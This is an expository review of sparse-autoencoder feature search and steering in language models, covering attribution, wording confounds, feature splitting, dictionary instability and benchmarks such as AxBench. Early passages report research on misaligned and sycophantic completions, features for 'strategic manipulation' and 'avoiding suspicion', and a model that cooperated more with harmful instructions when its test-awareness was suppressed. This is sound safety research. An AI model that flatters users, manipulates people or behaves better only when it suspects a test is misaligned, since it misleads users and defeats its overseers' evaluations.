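Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, needed only one model for their search, whereas comparing two models requires access to both. They sampled an OpenAI model repeatedly on the same prompts and paired its misaligned answers with its acceptable ones, which gave 35 pairs. A second study did the same for "undesirable validation", a behaviour close to sycophancy in which a model wrongly endorses a user's beliefs, and obtained 148 pairs.

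They scored features by attribution, an estimate of how much a feature contributed to an answer. Let *a* be the activation at one token of the prompt, *ā* the average activation over many prompts, and *g* the gradient of the loss on the answer, which gives the change in loss for a small change in *a*. A lower loss means a more likely answer. For feature *i*,

attribution = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

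The first factor measures whether moving along the feature's direction would make the answer more likely. The second measures whether the activation already lies further along that direction than usual. The researchers averaged the product of the two over the prompt for the bad answer, then subtracted the same average for the acceptable answer. Suppose (a − ā) · dᵢ is 3, and g · dᵢ is −0.2 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the acceptable one. The attributions are 0.6 and −0.3, so the feature scores 0.9.

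Both answers follow the same prompt, so every feature has identical activations on the prompt and a frequency difference of zero. Attribution can still find the responsible features because the gradients differ. This solves a problem with the Big Five pairs, where a useful feature cancels out if it fires in the shared opening clause. However, attribution needs gradients, and its estimate is good only if the gradient stays roughly constant between *ā* and *a*.

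In both studies, the top 100 features by attribution included more that changed the behaviour than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. The comparison is imperfect because the activation differences came from two models and the attributions from one. The same feature ranked first in both studies. It fires on heated political argument and promotes words such as "outrage" and "screaming". Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The feature is useful for controlling both behaviours, but it seems to represent provocative language more than either one.

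Anthropic has used related methods to examine models before release. *White-Box Interpretability*, third-party notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes SAE features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and reports that gradient attribution identified which features were causally important.

Anthropic used contrast without an SAE to check whether Claude Opus 4.6's good behaviour depended on noticing it was being tested. The researchers recorded the model's activations on paired prompts, one indicating a test and the other real use, and subtracted the difference at every layer. They used a strength of 0.1, where 1 matches the average length of the activations in the middle layer, because higher values began to cause odd outputs. As controls, they built vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it. Suppressing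 the test-related vectors modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and had limited effects on most other tests. Anthropic notes that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case suppressing these vectors would also weaken a useful safeguard.

### Which behaviours gave a few strong features

The studies measured different things, so the effects in this table are not on a common scale:

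| Behaviour and model | Contrast | Features that worked | Clearest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama-3 8B | Harmful and harmless prompts | Three reported | Safety score up 9% to 19% |
| Sycophancy, Phi-3 Mini | Agreeing and disagreeing answers | None clearly | Agrees, then argues against the idea |
| Declining unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | Unknown and known names | One | Nearly all answers declined |
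| Misaligned persona, GPT-4o | Model after and before fine-tuning | Ten of 1,000 tested | Misalignment rises or falls with the sign |
| Misaligned persona, Gemma 3 27B | Bad-advice and good-advice models | At least one very strong | 62% of answers misaligned |
| Undesirable validation, OpenAI model | Bad and good answers to one prompt | One dominant | Behaviour up 40% |

The search gave the clearest results for unknown names and misaligned personas. Whether a name is familiar is a single distinction, which the model computes at a predictable point in the text. Villains and sarcastic narrators are common in the books and web pages that models learn from, so it makes sense that a dictionary would have features for them.

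Refusal is harder to trace to a few features. Two were enough to control it in Phi-3 Mini, but other researchers found it more spread out. *REINS* (2026) describes the refusal signal as spread across layers, which makes editing one feature too small an intervention, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the decoder directions of several refusal features. Part of the disagreement may come from mixing up the act of refusing with the reasons for it. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a feature for infectious disease made Gemma 2 2B refuse a question about a laboratory experiment, and the refusal was about disease. There could be as many such triggers as there are dangerous subjects. Contrasting harmful and harmless prompts will tend to find the triggers, while contrasting refusals and compliant answers to the same prompts should favour features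 for the act itself.

The two results on sycophancy come from different models, dictionaries, examples and scores, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The features found in Phi-3 Mini may be weak more because the contrast used multiple-choice answers than because of sycophancy itself. Running the attribution method on Phi-3 Mini's own flattering and frank answers would help settle this.

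## When the feature tracks wording and not the behaviour

A feature can pass the frequency screen because it responds to words that accompany the behaviour. Ma and colleagues make the strongest case for this worry. They asked whether features that separate reasoning traces from other text represent reasoning or only its stock phrases, such as "wait" and "let's break down". None of the features they closely examined met their criteria for a reasoning feature.

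### Why a sparsity penalty favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues begin with a simplified mathematical model of the activation on a reasoning trace:

h = a v₁ + b g

v₁ is the direction of a cue that appears in every trace, such as the word "wait". The vector g stands for whatever differs from one trace to the next, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is a random mixture of *n* other directions, all perpendicular to v₁ and to each other, and its squared length averages 1. a and b set the sizes of the two parts.

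Suppose the SAE has an ideal dictionary, with one feature for the cue and one for each of the *n* other directions. Without a sparsity penalty it could rebuild h perfectly. With a penalty of λ times the total activity, the best code shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. The cue is a single coordinate of size a, so a − λ/2 of it survives. The varied part is spread over *n* coordinates with a typical size of only b/√n, and as *n* grows, more of them fall below the cut-off. The theorem limits how much of the varied part survives on average:

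surviving squared length ≤ b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

Since u² is proportional to *n*, the limit falls exponentially with the number of varied directions.

For a small numerical case, let a and b both be 1 and let λ be 0.4, so the cut-off is 0.2. The two parts then have the same average squared length before the penalty acts. The exact formula from the proof gives these shares:

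| Varied directions | Typical size of each coordinate | Share of cue kept | Share of varied part kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 64% | 50% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 64% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 64% | 1.2% |
| 225 | 0.07 | 64% | 0.04% |

However, the theorem is about stable and variable signals, not words and meanings. If all reasoning traces shared a direction for weighing up alternatives, that direction could be v₁, and the penalty would keep it. The penalty favours a feature that tracks a word only if wording is the main thing the traces have in common. That is an assumption of the example and has to be checked in a real model.

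The theorem also assumes that each trace uses a little of every varied direction. If each trace instead used just one of 100 directions at full strength, the SAE would keep 64% of that too. But there would still be no single reasoning feature. Each of the 100 features would fire on only about one trace in 100, so a frequency screen would discard them all.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar but weaker result for Top-K SAEs. With K = 50, as in Llama Scope, and no other features taking any of the 50 places, the SAE would keep about 93% of the varied part if the behaviour varies in 100 directions, and about 28% if it varies in 1,000. For SAEs like those in the Big Five experiment, the suppression is therefore severe only if the behaviour varies in many more than 50 directions or other content takes most of the places.

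### Putting the reasoning features to the test

Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature as one that fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must also stay inactive on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

In nearly all of 22 configurations, the researchers took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d. The configurations covered six models, several layers, two reasoning datasets and three ranking formulas. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most in reasoning text and inserted a few into ordinary web text. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start (less than 5% of a 64-token text) or scattering word pairs throughout, and classified the feature by whichever way had the largest effect.

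In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. This range includes small increases, with a Cohen's d as low as 0.2. Large increases, with a d of at least 0.8, occurred for between 23% and 66%. The results varied a good deal between models:

| Model | Large increase | Any increase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4B and 12B) | 23% to 66% | 45% to 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25% to 46% | 59% to 77% |
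| Llama-3.1-8B, with Llama Scope | 26% to 37% | 67% to 83% |
| Gemma-2 (2B and 9B) | 1% to 8% | 43% to 56% |

The second row uses the model from the Big Five experiment, but with a different SAE. Inserted words rarely had a large effect in the Gemma-2 models, so SAE features do not always depend on single tokens.

An increase also doesn't prove that a feature responds only to words. The word "wait" is some evidence that reasoning is under way, so a feature that tracks reasoning might activate slightly more when the word appears. In one configuration of Gemma-3 12B, inserting the words into web text raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, which closed nearly all of the gap with reasoning text, at 558. The median rose from 26 to 69, which closed only about a third of the gap with reasoning text, at 144.

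The lists of top features also depended heavily on the dataset. For the same Gemma-3 model and layer, the top 100 features for mathematical reasoning and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32 features. Features for reasoning in general should have appeared in both lists.

Ma and colleagues gave another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, up to 20 features per configuration that had not responded to inserted words. For each feature, Gemini read the texts that activated it, guessed what pattern it detects, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that should still activate the feature, and it counted if the activation reached half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning that should not activate the feature, and it counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds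 to produce three of each.

None of the 248 features examined from the main configurations was classified as a genuine reasoning feature, and 236 of those classifications were made with high confidence. Another 117 features from three additional models gave the same result. One feature in Gemma-3 4B, for example, responded to a first-person style with adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly", and fired even on a description of someone stocking a break room with coffee.

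This is strong evidence that these features don't detect reasoning, but the test is so strict that almost any feature might fail it. Some of the "non-reasoning" texts arguably contain reasoning, such as instructions that work out how tourists should reach a temple by crossing the jungle and then a river. Some of the paraphrases seem to have lost the reasoning they were supposed to preserve, including one that only lists uses of machine learning in healthcare. Running the protocol on a feature with a well-established meaning, such as one for a famous landmark, would show whether any feature can pass.

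Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3 12B with its top three features for mathematical reasoning, at twice their maximum activation. They measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science:

| Feature added | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| No. 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| No. 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| No. 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

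None of the features improved either score. The paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal, but one score fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the steered model was probably failing to produce usable answers. The experiment used only one steering strength and no random directions for comparison, so it cannot show whether steering damaged reasoning specifically or the model's output in general. Ma and colleagues treat the experiment as supplementary and say that steering performance is not a reliable sign of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

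They limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. A feature could respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning, or the model could spread reasoning over many features or represent it nonlinearly. They also say a feature tied to wording can still be useful for control. If adding a "wait" feature makes a model write "wait" more often, the model may then check its work, because it learned from texts where checking follows that word.

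### How far the criticism reaches matched pairs

The two texts in a Big Five pair share a situation and an opening clause and have similar sentence forms, unlike the reasoning traces and web text that Ma and colleagues compared. This removes most of the cues that Gemini found, such as academic phrasing and announcements of the next step. The personality features therefore may not fail at a similar rate.

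Varying the wording of the pairs also helps guard against choosing a feature that tracks a single word. On the reworded texts, the conscientiousness feature fired on 70% of the high-pole examples, and no single adverb of diligence is likely to appear in that many. But the theorem's "stable cue" could also be something that several words share. Language models represent words of similar meaning with similar directions, so "gently", "warmly" and "compassion" could share a component that is present in nearly every agreeable text. Training an SAE would then favour keeping that component for the same reason it favours keeping "wait".

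A direction shared by all warm words already represents something like warmth, so the line between wording and behaviour is less clear here. The important question is whether the feature depends on how the narrator behaves. For example, "I had no compassion to offer and did not let him down gently" uses the vocabulary of agreeableness but describes the opposite.

Most features active on a word with two meanings respond differently to each, but a sizeable minority respond to the word whichever meaning it has. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that 18% to 33% of the active features, depending on the layer and dictionary, fire for both meanings without clearly distinguishing them. A dictionary four times as large does not reduce this share.

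A behaviour can be as hard to separate from format as from vocabulary. When *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed the three features with the highest total activation during a model's step-by-step reasoning, mathematical typesetting became much rarer and boxed final answers almost disappeared. The paper concludes that the model doesn't handle reasoning and formatting in independent modules. Some of these features may instead mainly control the layout that normally accompanies written-out mathematics.

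### What activates the Big Five features

Zhang and colleagues list the tokens on which a feature fired most strongly, with up to three active tokens per high-pole text. These lists give some evidence about whether the feature tracks wording, and the next table summarises them. The percentages are shares of the texts on which the feature fired, and the averages are this report's own calculations from the published shares.

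| Feature | High-pole texts where it fired | Average peaks recorded per text | Common tokens among the peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 | 1.9 | "and" (24%), "gently" (18%), "offer" (13%), "empathy" (8%) |
| Conscientiousness | 347 | 1.2 | full stop (99.7%), "and" (7%) |
| Extraversion | 429 | 2.6 | "energy" (16%), "and" (16%), "enthusiasm" (11%) |
| Neuroticism | 322 | 2.3 | "and" (45%), "feel" (30%) |
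| Openness | 234 | 2.4 | "and" (29%), "unconventional" (21%), "norms" (12%), "conventional" (10%) |

The agreeableness feature has the clearest link to vocabulary. About a third of its recorded peaks fall on a dozen or so words and word fragments related to kindness. No single word explains the feature, since it peaks on even "gently" in only 37 of the 500 agreeable texts, but the group as a whole might.

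The conscientiousness feature, by contrast, was active at the full stop in 346 of the 347 texts. It was inactive on "meticulously", "organise" and the other words that reveal the trait. The table has only 404 peaks for the 347 texts, so the feature fired on exactly one token in at least 290 of them.

The feature probably fires on the full stop because that is the first token at which the model has read the whole sentence. Attention can bring information from the earlier words to that position, and the feature responds to some part of the result. It is unlikely to be a punctuation detector, since the unconscientious sentences in the printed examples end in full stops too. A punctuation detector would also have fired on nearly all of the 500 unconscientious sentences in the reworded texts, but the feature fired on only 20.

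That part could represent a judgement that the narrator acted conscientiously, or approval of the narrator's conduct in general. It could also be a count of words associated with diligence, since attention can carry forward information about individual words as easily as a summary of their meaning. The position of the peak rules out the simplest explanation but doesn't show which of these is correct.

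The openness feature may have performed so poorly because it responds to any discussion of convention, whether the narrator defends it or breaks with it. Its peaks include "conventional" and "traditional" as well as "unconventional" and "novel", although all of these texts have open-minded narrators. A response to convention in general would explain why the feature also fired on 113 of the 500 reworded low-pole texts, and why steering with it barely changed the questionnaire score. Peaks on the low-pole texts would help to check this, but Zhang and colleagues report only those on the high-pole texts.

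For neuroticism, the word "feel" is suspect. Activation peaked on it in 98 texts, and an anxious narrator is more likely to use it ("I feel overwhelmed") than a calm one (who "remains composed"). A feature could therefore separate the two poles by detecting the word rather than anxiety.

The paraphrase replication doesn't settle these questions, because the new texts still use typical trait words. Nobody has tested whether the five features fire on kind or diligent conduct described without such words, or stay inactive when the words appear in a description of the opposite conduct. Some features changed the questionnaire score, which is indirect evidence that they track more than wording. The model only had to choose an option, so a feature that only made it write "gently" more often would have had little effect. But a feature that made it prefer warmly worded options could still have raised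 the score.

### Features that read a number

Wording can mislead a search even when the cue is a number. In an informal experiment described on a forum, a hobbyist fine-tuned a small Gemma 4 model on conversations that began with five personality scores between 0 and 1. The training answers matched the scores, but nothing explained what the numbers meant. The hobbyist then varied one score over ten values and found SAE features whose activations followed it closely, some with a correlation of about 0.9.

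Steering with the features had little or no reliable effect on personality, even though they had looked like internal controls for it. They seemed to be features for numerals, quantities or measurements. Arad and colleagues call these input features. A CAA vector built from high-trait and low-trait prompts did shift the personality of the answers, most clearly for neuroticism.

The experimenter next ranked every feature by how closely its decoder direction matched this vector. For neuroticism, the number-reading features had a median rank of 7,695, and none was in the top 32. Features found by contrasting anxious with calm language had a median rank of 70, and 11 were in the top 32. This second group was likely to match the vector because both came from contrasts between high-trait and low-trait text, so the gap is less impressive than it looks.

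The neuroticism score in the prompt had essentially no correlation with the neuroticism of the answer (−0.015 over 90 answers). The model had apparently not learned to act on the score, and if so, a feature that detects the score could not be expected to control the trait. The experiment is still a good warning against selecting features by correlation alone, but it is weaker evidence that a model whose answers do follow the score would use separate features to detect it and to express the trait. In a smaller test on refusal, the features that detected harmful requests overlapped substantially with those in the steering direction, sharing 13 of the top 32.

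A poor match with a dense steering vector is also a weak reason to reject a feature. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 components in at most 0.4% of cases. The failure of direct steering with the number-reading features is therefore better evidence against them than their rank is.

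### Tests for token cues

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran more careful tests for wording. They looked for features that detect five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (revising a choice after meeting an obstacle). They fixed each feature and its activation cut-off in advance, allowing it to fire on at most 5% of ordinary documents. Then they had a language model rewrite 100 held-out passages per kind in two ways, once removing the cue words but keeping the reasoning, and once doing the reverse.

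With ordinary SAEs, which encode one token at a time, the backtracking feature fired on less than 5% of the passages without cue words, no more often than on ordinary documents. With an SAE that encodes the average activation over a span of text, it fired on 66%. So one feature can fire on a kind of reasoning without its usual vocabulary, and training SAEs on single tokens may cause part of the problem. However, the comparison favours the span-level SAE, because Wang and colleagues chose some of the cue words by looking at what activated the token-level features. Other words that activate the span-level feature could have remained in the rewritten passages.

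The same two rewrites would work for the Big Five features. Together with the original pairs, they give four sets of texts:

| | Trait words present | Trait words absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Trait present** | Original high-pole text (rate A) | Paraphrase without the words (rate B) |
| **Trait absent** | Low-pole text with the words added (rate C) | Original low-pole text (rate D) |

If each rate is the share of texts on which the feature fires, then

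behaviour effect = ((A − C) + (B − D)) / 2

wording effect = ((A − B) + (C − D)) / 2

The two effects add up to A − D, the original frequency difference, so the test splits that difference into a part due to behaviour and a part due to wording. The agreeableness feature had rates of 0.448 and 0.128 on the reworded pairs. If it fired on 15% of paraphrases without kind words and 40% of unkind texts with them, the behaviour effect would be 0.035 and the wording effect 0.285, so nearly all of the 0.32 difference would come from wording. With 100 texts in each set, the standard error of either effect is at most about 0.05.

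A full check of a candidate could go as follows:

1. List the suspect words. Include the tokens where the feature peaks and any words that are much more common on one pole. The second group is essential for a feature like the one for conscientiousness, whose peak token is a full stop.
2. Insert a few of these words into neutral texts, and insert equally common but unrelated words into copies of the same texts. Record the feature's activation up to the end of each sentence and not just on the inserted words. A much larger rise with the suspect words points to a token cue.
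3. Have a language model rewrite the high-pole texts without any word on the list or its close relatives. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should confirm that the trait is still apparent, since a paraphrase can easily lose the behaviour along with the words.
4. Write low-pole texts that contain the listed words. For example, a narrator could praise a colleague who "meticulously organises" her work and then ignore the deadline.
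5. Run the encoder on all four sets and calculate the two effects, keeping the feature and its cut-off fixed.
6. Steer the model while preventing it from writing the listed words, and have a judge rate the trait in its answers. If the trait still changes, the feature controls more than that vocabulary.

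## One feature, several features or no autoencoder

Zhang and colleagues steered with one feature per personality trait, while Courtis and Hu got their best results for conscientiousness with 39 features. A behaviour will often need more than one feature because of how SAEs learn. But the SAE becomes harder to justify once a method uses dozens of features, because the same contrast pairs yield a steering vector without an SAE.

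### How a dictionary divides a concept

In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A feature for mathematics might split into features for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L". They detected splits by training a classifier on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. For the letter L, the classifier improved sharply when they added the second feature.

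A contrastive search could miss a trait that the autoencoder splits into several features. If conscientiousness had a separate feature for each facet, each feature might fire on too few texts to pass the screen.

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific feature already contains its direction. Chanin and colleagues found that feature 6510 fires on most tokens beginning with "s" but not on the token "short". Feature 1085, which is specific to the word "short", fires there instead. It contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off feature 1085 affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed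 the "starts with S" part from feature 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty causes this. The word "short" always starts with "s", so one feature that points along both the "short" and "starts with s" directions rebuilds the token with less activity than two separate features. To confirm the cause, Chanin and colleagues trained a tiny SAE on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only with another, the SAE learned a general feature that switched off whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language model SAEs they tested, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not remove it.

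Absorption is probably a bigger problem for finding a feature than for steering with it. Suppose a feature for meeting deadlines has absorbed part of a general feature for conscientiousness. The general feature would then not activate on the pairs about deadlines, so its frequency difference would fall. But in the artificial example, the general feature's decoder direction was still correct, so adding it should still work. Steering with the deadline feature would also add conscientiousness, along with unwanted talk of deadlines.

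### Two dictionaries for the same model

The features an SAE learns also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to make the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

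Training more SAEs helps only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single dictionary can lack an interpretable feature that another run would find. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and Top-K SAEs, the design behind Llama Scope, overlapped less than SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activity. According to Barez and colleagues, frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be the most stable, which should help a search that requires a feature to fire on a fifth of the texts.

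An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without having learned a stable set of features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, 5 million tokens were enough for reconstructions nearly as good as the reference SAE's, but only 2% of the features closely matched features in the reference SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

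The disagreement may be less serious than these figures suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 of 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space lay in a single plane. SAEs with different starting weights recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but found different directions within the plane. Some unstable features in real SAEs could likewise be different descriptions of the same small region of the model's activity, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

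A successful steering test remains valid even if another SAE would not have found the same direction, because the test measures what that direction does in the model. But instability weakens the claim that the model itself contains "the extraversion feature". It also means that failing to find a good feature for a trait in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has no suitable direction. For openness, however, two different SAEs gave weak results, so the choice of dictionary probably isn't the whole explanation.

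### Building one vector from many features

The obvious response to splitting is to steer with several features at once. The usual approach adds the features more active on the positive texts and subtracts those more active on the negative texts, each in proportion to its average activation. Three recent methods differ mainly in how they choose and weight the features.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use the SAE as a filter. They rank features by the difference in average activation between the two sets and keep the top *k*. They then set all other features to zero, rebuild every activation vector from what remains and add back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Finally, they compute a steering vector from the filtered activations as if there had been no SAE. If Dᵢ is the difference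 in feature *i*'s average activation between the two sets, the ordinary difference of means is

v = (sum of Dᵢ dᵢ over all features) + (difference in reconstruction error)

and the sparse autoencoder-denoised concept vector (SDCV) is

v = (sum of Dᵢ dᵢ over the top k features) + (difference in reconstruction error)

The method therefore removes the contribution of the lower-ranked features from a dense vector. Any noise in the reconstruction error stays in.

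Zhao and colleagues tested this on six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, with 50 prompts each. Their success rate is the rise in the share of answers that show the wanted behaviour. They also applied the filter to a linear probe, a classifier whose weights serve as the steering vector. The table gives averages over the six behaviours, calculated here from their results:

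| Vector | No filter | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

They conclude that filtering generally helps, but they compare the best of four values of *k* for each behaviour with a single unfiltered result. At any fixed *k*, filtering made the probe worse on average. For the difference of means, the largest average gain was 11 more successes in 300 answers. Success generally fell when they amplified the discarded features, which fits the idea that those features are noise. But almost any distortion of a steering vector would probably make it work less well.

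The second method deals with splitting directly. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, point out that when a concept splits, some of the resulting features may score highly in a contrast while others, just as useful for steering, score poorly. They start from the top-ranked features and add the features whose directions are most similar to them, drawn from a larger pool of candidates. Each neighbour gets a reduced weight:

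new weight = old weight × highest cosine similarity to any top-ranked feature

They added neighbours to four existing selection rules, on three tasks and two models. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by 1.4 percentage points on average. One of the four rules ranks features by the difference in activation frequency, the same score that Zhang and colleagues used. Its success rates, in per cent, were:

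| Model and task | No steering | CAA | Frequency difference | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, less toxic text | 62.8 | 67.9 | 73.1 | 74.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.4 | 48.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 68.9 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-2 2B, less toxic text | 62.5 | 70.8 | 72.9 | 73.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 58.9 | 59.5 |

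In a knowledge conflict, text in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Choosing many features by frequency difference beat CAA in five of the six rows, even without the neighbours, so most of the advantage over CAA came from the basic contrast.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of features from 100 to 1,500. Success rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell. In another test, they kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random choice from those ranked between 50th and 150th. Some of the 32 random versions beat the original top 100. A few would probably do so by chance, but the result suggests that the exact ranking beyond the first few dozen features matters little.

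Morise drops the ranking altogether. His method, described earlier for its choice of safety features, adds up the divergence jᵢ over all features to measure how far the model's firing pattern is from that of the target texts. It then predicts how this total would change if a feature joined the steering vector. If *e* is the initial slope of the total as the feature's weight increases and *q* is its curvature, then

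best weight = −e / q

fall in total divergence = e² / (2q)

The method adds the feature that causes the largest fall, recalculates all the weights and repeats. It skips features that would make the firing pattern too different from that of ordinary text.

Morise tested his method by having a model write a question about a topic and using steering to control which of seven types of question it wrote, such as a question about causes, evidence or alternatives. On Llama-3.1-8B, his vectors reached a higher peak score than SDCV vectors for every type except questions about scope. When he required well-formed questions, 85% of the outputs matched the target for evidence questions, compared with 49% for SDCV and 55% for a prompt that asked for that type. For questions about causes, the prompt did much better, with 86% compared with 44% for his method and 39% for SDCV.

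On Gemma-2 9B, the advantage of Morise's method over SDCV depended on the layer. Averaged over the seven types, the two were almost level in layer 20 (87% and 86%), but his method led by 95% to 88% in layer 31. The prompt averaged 82%, mainly because it did badly on questions about scope. The comparison with the prompt somewhat favours steering, because Morise reports the best result over many steering strengths and the prompt had no such setting to tune.

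### What a long list of features costs

A researcher who steers with one feature can read the texts that activate it and get a clear idea of what the vector does. This is still possible with ten features, and the researcher can also leave out each feature in turn to see what changes. An SDCV vector has 1,000 to 10,000 features, so nobody will read the texts for all of them, and leaving out any single feature will rarely have a visible effect.

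Even the highest-ranked features can be hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues print automatic labels for the top five features in a search for toxicity. Two of the labels, anger and sexual vulgarity, fit toxicity, but the others concern creativity in art and design, differing perspectives in relationships, and medical test results. A feature's neighbours don't always clarify what it represents. The anger feature's neighbours include profanity and strong negative emotions, at cosine similarities of about 0.2, but the relationships feature's neighbours include errors in computer programs, at 0.44. The labels may be wrong, in which case a researcher cannot use them to check the vector.

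Morise's much shorter list presents the same difficulty, since six of his ten most influential safety features had no obvious connection with safety. Choosing features for their predicted effect does not favour ones that people can interpret.

### AxBench and the reply to it

Doubts about SAE steering became much more serious in January 2025, when *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other ways of controlling a model. The paper tested two layers of Gemma-2 2B and two of Gemma-2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, the positive examples were answers that a language model wrote to include it, and the negative examples were ordinary answers to other instructions. Each method had 144 labelled examples to learn from.

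The first task was to detect a concept in new texts, including difficult negatives that use a related word in a different sense. The second was to steer the model so that it worked the concept into its answers to everyday instructions. The judge's three ratings, each from 0 to 2, combine through the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. A steered model therefore gets no credit for mentioning the concept in gibberish. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and scored the best one on five others. The averages over the four layers were:

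| Method | Detection (ROC-AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | Not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

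LoRA and LoReFT are fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of extra parameters. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction to both detect a concept and produce it. They concluded that SAEs are not competitive at either task, and that steering in general remains far behind prompting and fine-tuning.

The row for features chosen with labelled examples matters most for contrastive searches. The other methods had training data and the SAE did not, so Wu and colleagues also used the data to pick, for each concept, the feature that best separated positive from negative examples. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. This is consistent with the Big Five study, in which only 19% of candidates passed the steering test. AxBench took the best detector in one layer and never checked whether other good detectors steered better.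 It is therefore strong evidence against choosing a feature by contrast alone, but it doesn't test the full method of Zhang and colleagues. The problem isn't limited to SAEs, since the linear probe was among the best detectors and steered even worse than the features did.

Arad and colleagues replied by filtering out features that have little effect on the next word. *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) instead attributes the low AxBench scores to the features' labels. On several of the Stack Exchange forums, steering Gemma-2 9B with the features that best matched people's own tags scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference. Prompting still scored higher overall, though the gap had mostly closed on the concept rating alone. A random sample of features with their original labels scored about as low as in AxBench, so an easier test doesn't explain the improvement. Sparsity doesn't explain it either,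 since denser and sparser SAEs steered about equally well.

The comparison with LoRA is uncertain because the LoRA score comes from AxBench, which used its own concepts and different layers. Prompting improved when the labels became simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. LoRA was also the weaker of the two fine-tuning methods in the table.

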